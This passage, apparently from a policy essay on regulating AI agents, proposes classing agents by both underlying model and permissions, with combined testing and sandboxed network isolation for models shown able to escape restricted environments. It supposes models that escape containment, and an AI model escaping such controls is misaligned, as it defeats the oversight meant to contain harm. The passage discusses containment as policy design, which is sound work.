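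The last scheme builds that link into its rules. If tests show that a model can escape restricted environments, any agent that uses it has to run where a separate system controls every outside connection. A pharmacy agent that summarises notes stays in the low tier but has to meet this condition if it uses such a model, though not if it uses a weaker one. This fits the invented figures for deployment A, where isolating the stronger model removed most of the expected harm.

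Classing agents by both model and permissions would require testing the two together, much like the autonomy certificates that Feng and colleagues propose, but a regulator wouldn't have to test every deployment. With 20 widely used models and five standard sets of permissions, it would need 100 combined tests in each round. An agent with permissions outside the standard sets would need either its own test or fewer permissions. Models with public weights would be harder to cover, because a customer can retrain one until the original results no longer apply. The regulator could treat whoever retrains such a model as its developer, but only if it can find them.
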